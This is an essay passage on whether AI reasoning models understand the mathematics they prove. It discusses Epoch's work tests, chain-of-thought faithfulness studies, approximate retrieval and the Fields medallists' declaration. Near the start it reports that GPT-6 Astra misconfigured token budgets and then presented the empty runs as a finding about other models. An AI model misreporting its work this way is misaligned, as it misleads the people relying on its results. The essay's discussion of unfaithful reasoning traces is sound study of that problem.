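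Proving a theorem is only part of research, though, and models do worse at some other parts. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, gave leading models tasks from its staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a task in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. A person can also set the budget too low, but someone who understood how it affected the runs should have suspected the budget when so many returned no answer.

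The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The tasks come from a single organisation with its own house style, and some failures were matters of taste, such as a cluttered chart. But relying on a first attempt is the opposite of wide search. The models may persist in mathematics because they can tell when an argument has failed, and stop early in open-ended work because they have no similar way to tell that a first idea is poor.

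### The chain of thought as evidence

A correct proof doesn't show how the model found it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that anyone who wonders about the unit distance proof can look at the model's chain of thought, because "the model is reasoning like a human would". But OpenAI had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another OpenAI model. The company hasn't published raw chains of thought since it introduced reasoning models in 2024. For the October results, it released summaries and prompts for only ten of the proofs.

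Raw text might not settle the matter either. The earlier finding that a model's stated rule for a grid puzzle may not be the rule it used seems to apply to written reasoning in general. Quanta Magazine describes several experiments that point this way:

- In 2024, researchers at New York University replaced the chain of thought with strings of dots, and found that the dots could work as well as readable text.
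- In 2025, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones. Its performance on a formal reasoning task didn't suffer. A model trained only on correct chains still sometimes wrote invalid ones on the way to a correct solution.
- Also in 2025, researchers at Northeastern University and Berkeley found that between 30% and 60% of the steps written by leading open models had "minimal causal impact" on their answers to mathematics questions.

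Each dot is an extra token that gives the network another round of internal calculation, and later tokens can draw on the results. A model can therefore use dots to do more work before it answers. This experiment is good evidence that useful work can happen without appearing in the written text, but it is not evidence that the work is shallow.

The third result can also be read more favorably, because some of the steps with little effect may be checks. If a student solves an equation correctly and then substitutes the answer back in to check it, deleting the check changes nothing, but checking was still sensible. Other steps may be padding, and the figure alone isn't enough to tell which are which.

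If a model does as well with irrelevant steps as with correct ones, it can't be getting its answer by following what the steps mean, at least on that task. Reinforcement learning mostly rewards the final answer, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning models, doubts that it encourages faithful chains of thought. A model trained on vast amounts of written reasoning would probably produce a plausible chain whether or not it had used one, so a plausible chain is very weak evidence that it understands. A muddled chain is also weak evidence against understanding, since the model may not have used it to reach the answer.

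### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati's explanation is that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model has absorbed an enormous number of worked examples. Its intermediate text, even if meaningless, makes it more likely to produce something similar to the relevant examples, as mumbling a few words can jog a person's memory. The model then combines these pieces into a plausible answer.

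This would account for the dots and the wrong chains. It would also help explain why models have improved so quickly in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and so provide abundant training signals. Kambhampati doesn't deny the results. He said "We are in wondrous times" when Quanta Magazine asked him about the unit distance proof.

Long proofs are hard to explain as approximate retrieval, because small errors accumulate, as they do over the moves of a long puzzle. A model that retrieved each of 1,000 steps correctly 99% of the time would get the whole proof right about once in 23,000 attempts. To have an even chance, it would need to get each step right more than 99.9% of the time, or notice and repair its mistakes. In some systems, external software can find the mistakes, but Bubeck dismissed the suggestion that OpenAI's model had used Lean to check the unit distance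 proof. If the model had no such help, it either retrieved steps with extraordinary precision or could tell which steps followed from which. Being able to tell which steps follow is a large part of understanding a proof. Retrieval that precise would be close to the possibility that Mitchell and Krakauer raised, in which huge stores of correlations do everything that concepts do for people.

Approximate retrieval may well describe how a model works without ruling out that the model understands. To be a competing explanation, it has to predict failures that understanding would not, such as proofs that go wrong when the training data contains no similar problem. Outsiders can't easily test that on the leading models, because companies keep the models' inner workings secret.

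Bubeck responded to Apple's puzzle results by saying that the critics had studied obsolete models. This objection also partly applies to the chain-of-thought studies, because they date from 2024 and 2025 and several used small or open models. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such findings may not apply to the newest systems. However, a newer model isn't more likely to write faithful chains of thought just because it solves harder problems. Developers would have to reward faithfulness or show that it emerges without a reward, and a rewritten summary can't show that.

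The vocabulary makes it easy to forget this. In 1976 Drew McDermott mocked researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone. If "chain of thought" had a similarly neutral name, it would probably convince people of a model's understanding less often than the proofs do.

### The mathematicians' understanding and the model's

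In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as a benchmark. Their declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight. They write that a solution used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then study, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. They fear that large numbers of true-or-false answers will leave no time for that work.

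The declaration is mainly about what the mathematical community understands, though people sometimes quote it as if it denied that models understand mathematics. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, made this point when he welcomed an earlier statement, the Leiden Declaration. He says in IMA's *AI is challenging the core values of mathematics* that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding". Either kind of understanding can occur without the other. A model might grasp a proof that no person has yet understood, or people might learn a great deal from a proof that a program found by blind search.

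The declaration is still indirectly relevant to the model, because it explains why solving a famous problem used to be such good evidence of understanding. People couldn't solve one without new insight, just as they couldn't pass keystone questions with the concept wrong. We need the evidence about search and retrieval, not the medallists' authority, to determine whether the same is true of models.

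Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but didn't sign it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he describes a spectrum between mathematicians who seek understanding in order to solve problems and those who solve problems in order to understand. He also gives an example of learning from a failed attempt. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by looking at the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the gaps between those are always 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but when a teacher later covered difference sequences, he understood them much better because he had found them himself.

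A language model doesn't usually gain anything like this from solving a problem. Its weights stay the same unless its developers train it further, so whatever it worked out is gone from the network when the session ends. The model may still have understood the proof while writing it, but someone has to extract the insight from the paper if it is to last. The medallists' worry about the community would therefore remain even if the models understood everything they proved.

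Others think the medallists set too high a standard for understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than one person can fully absorb. M. Levent Doğan, the other respondent, agrees that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why, but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems yet remain limited in other respects.

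### If the proof is right, does it matter?

Bubeck thinks it is "more interesting and more productive" to discuss what models can do than to explain their successes away. Melanie Mitchell sees the appeal of this view. She compares reasoning models to AlphaFold, Google's protein structure predictor, which relies on statistical associations that nobody can spell out and seems to work anyway. The case for focusing on results is even stronger for a theorem with a Lean proof, because the theorem is true whether or not its author understood it, and other mathematicians can safely build on it.

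But Lean verifies only the theorem it checks. Mitchell argues that people need "the right answer for the right reason" to trust a model, including in fields where nobody can verify the answer. Someone who asks a model to design an experiment or interpret a surprising result has to rely on its record elsewhere, and that record is useful only if whatever produced the earlier successes also works in the new case. For example, GPT-6 Astra's report on its empty runs would have looked like an ordinary finding to a reader who didn't know how it had set the token budget, and no proof checker would have caught the mistake.
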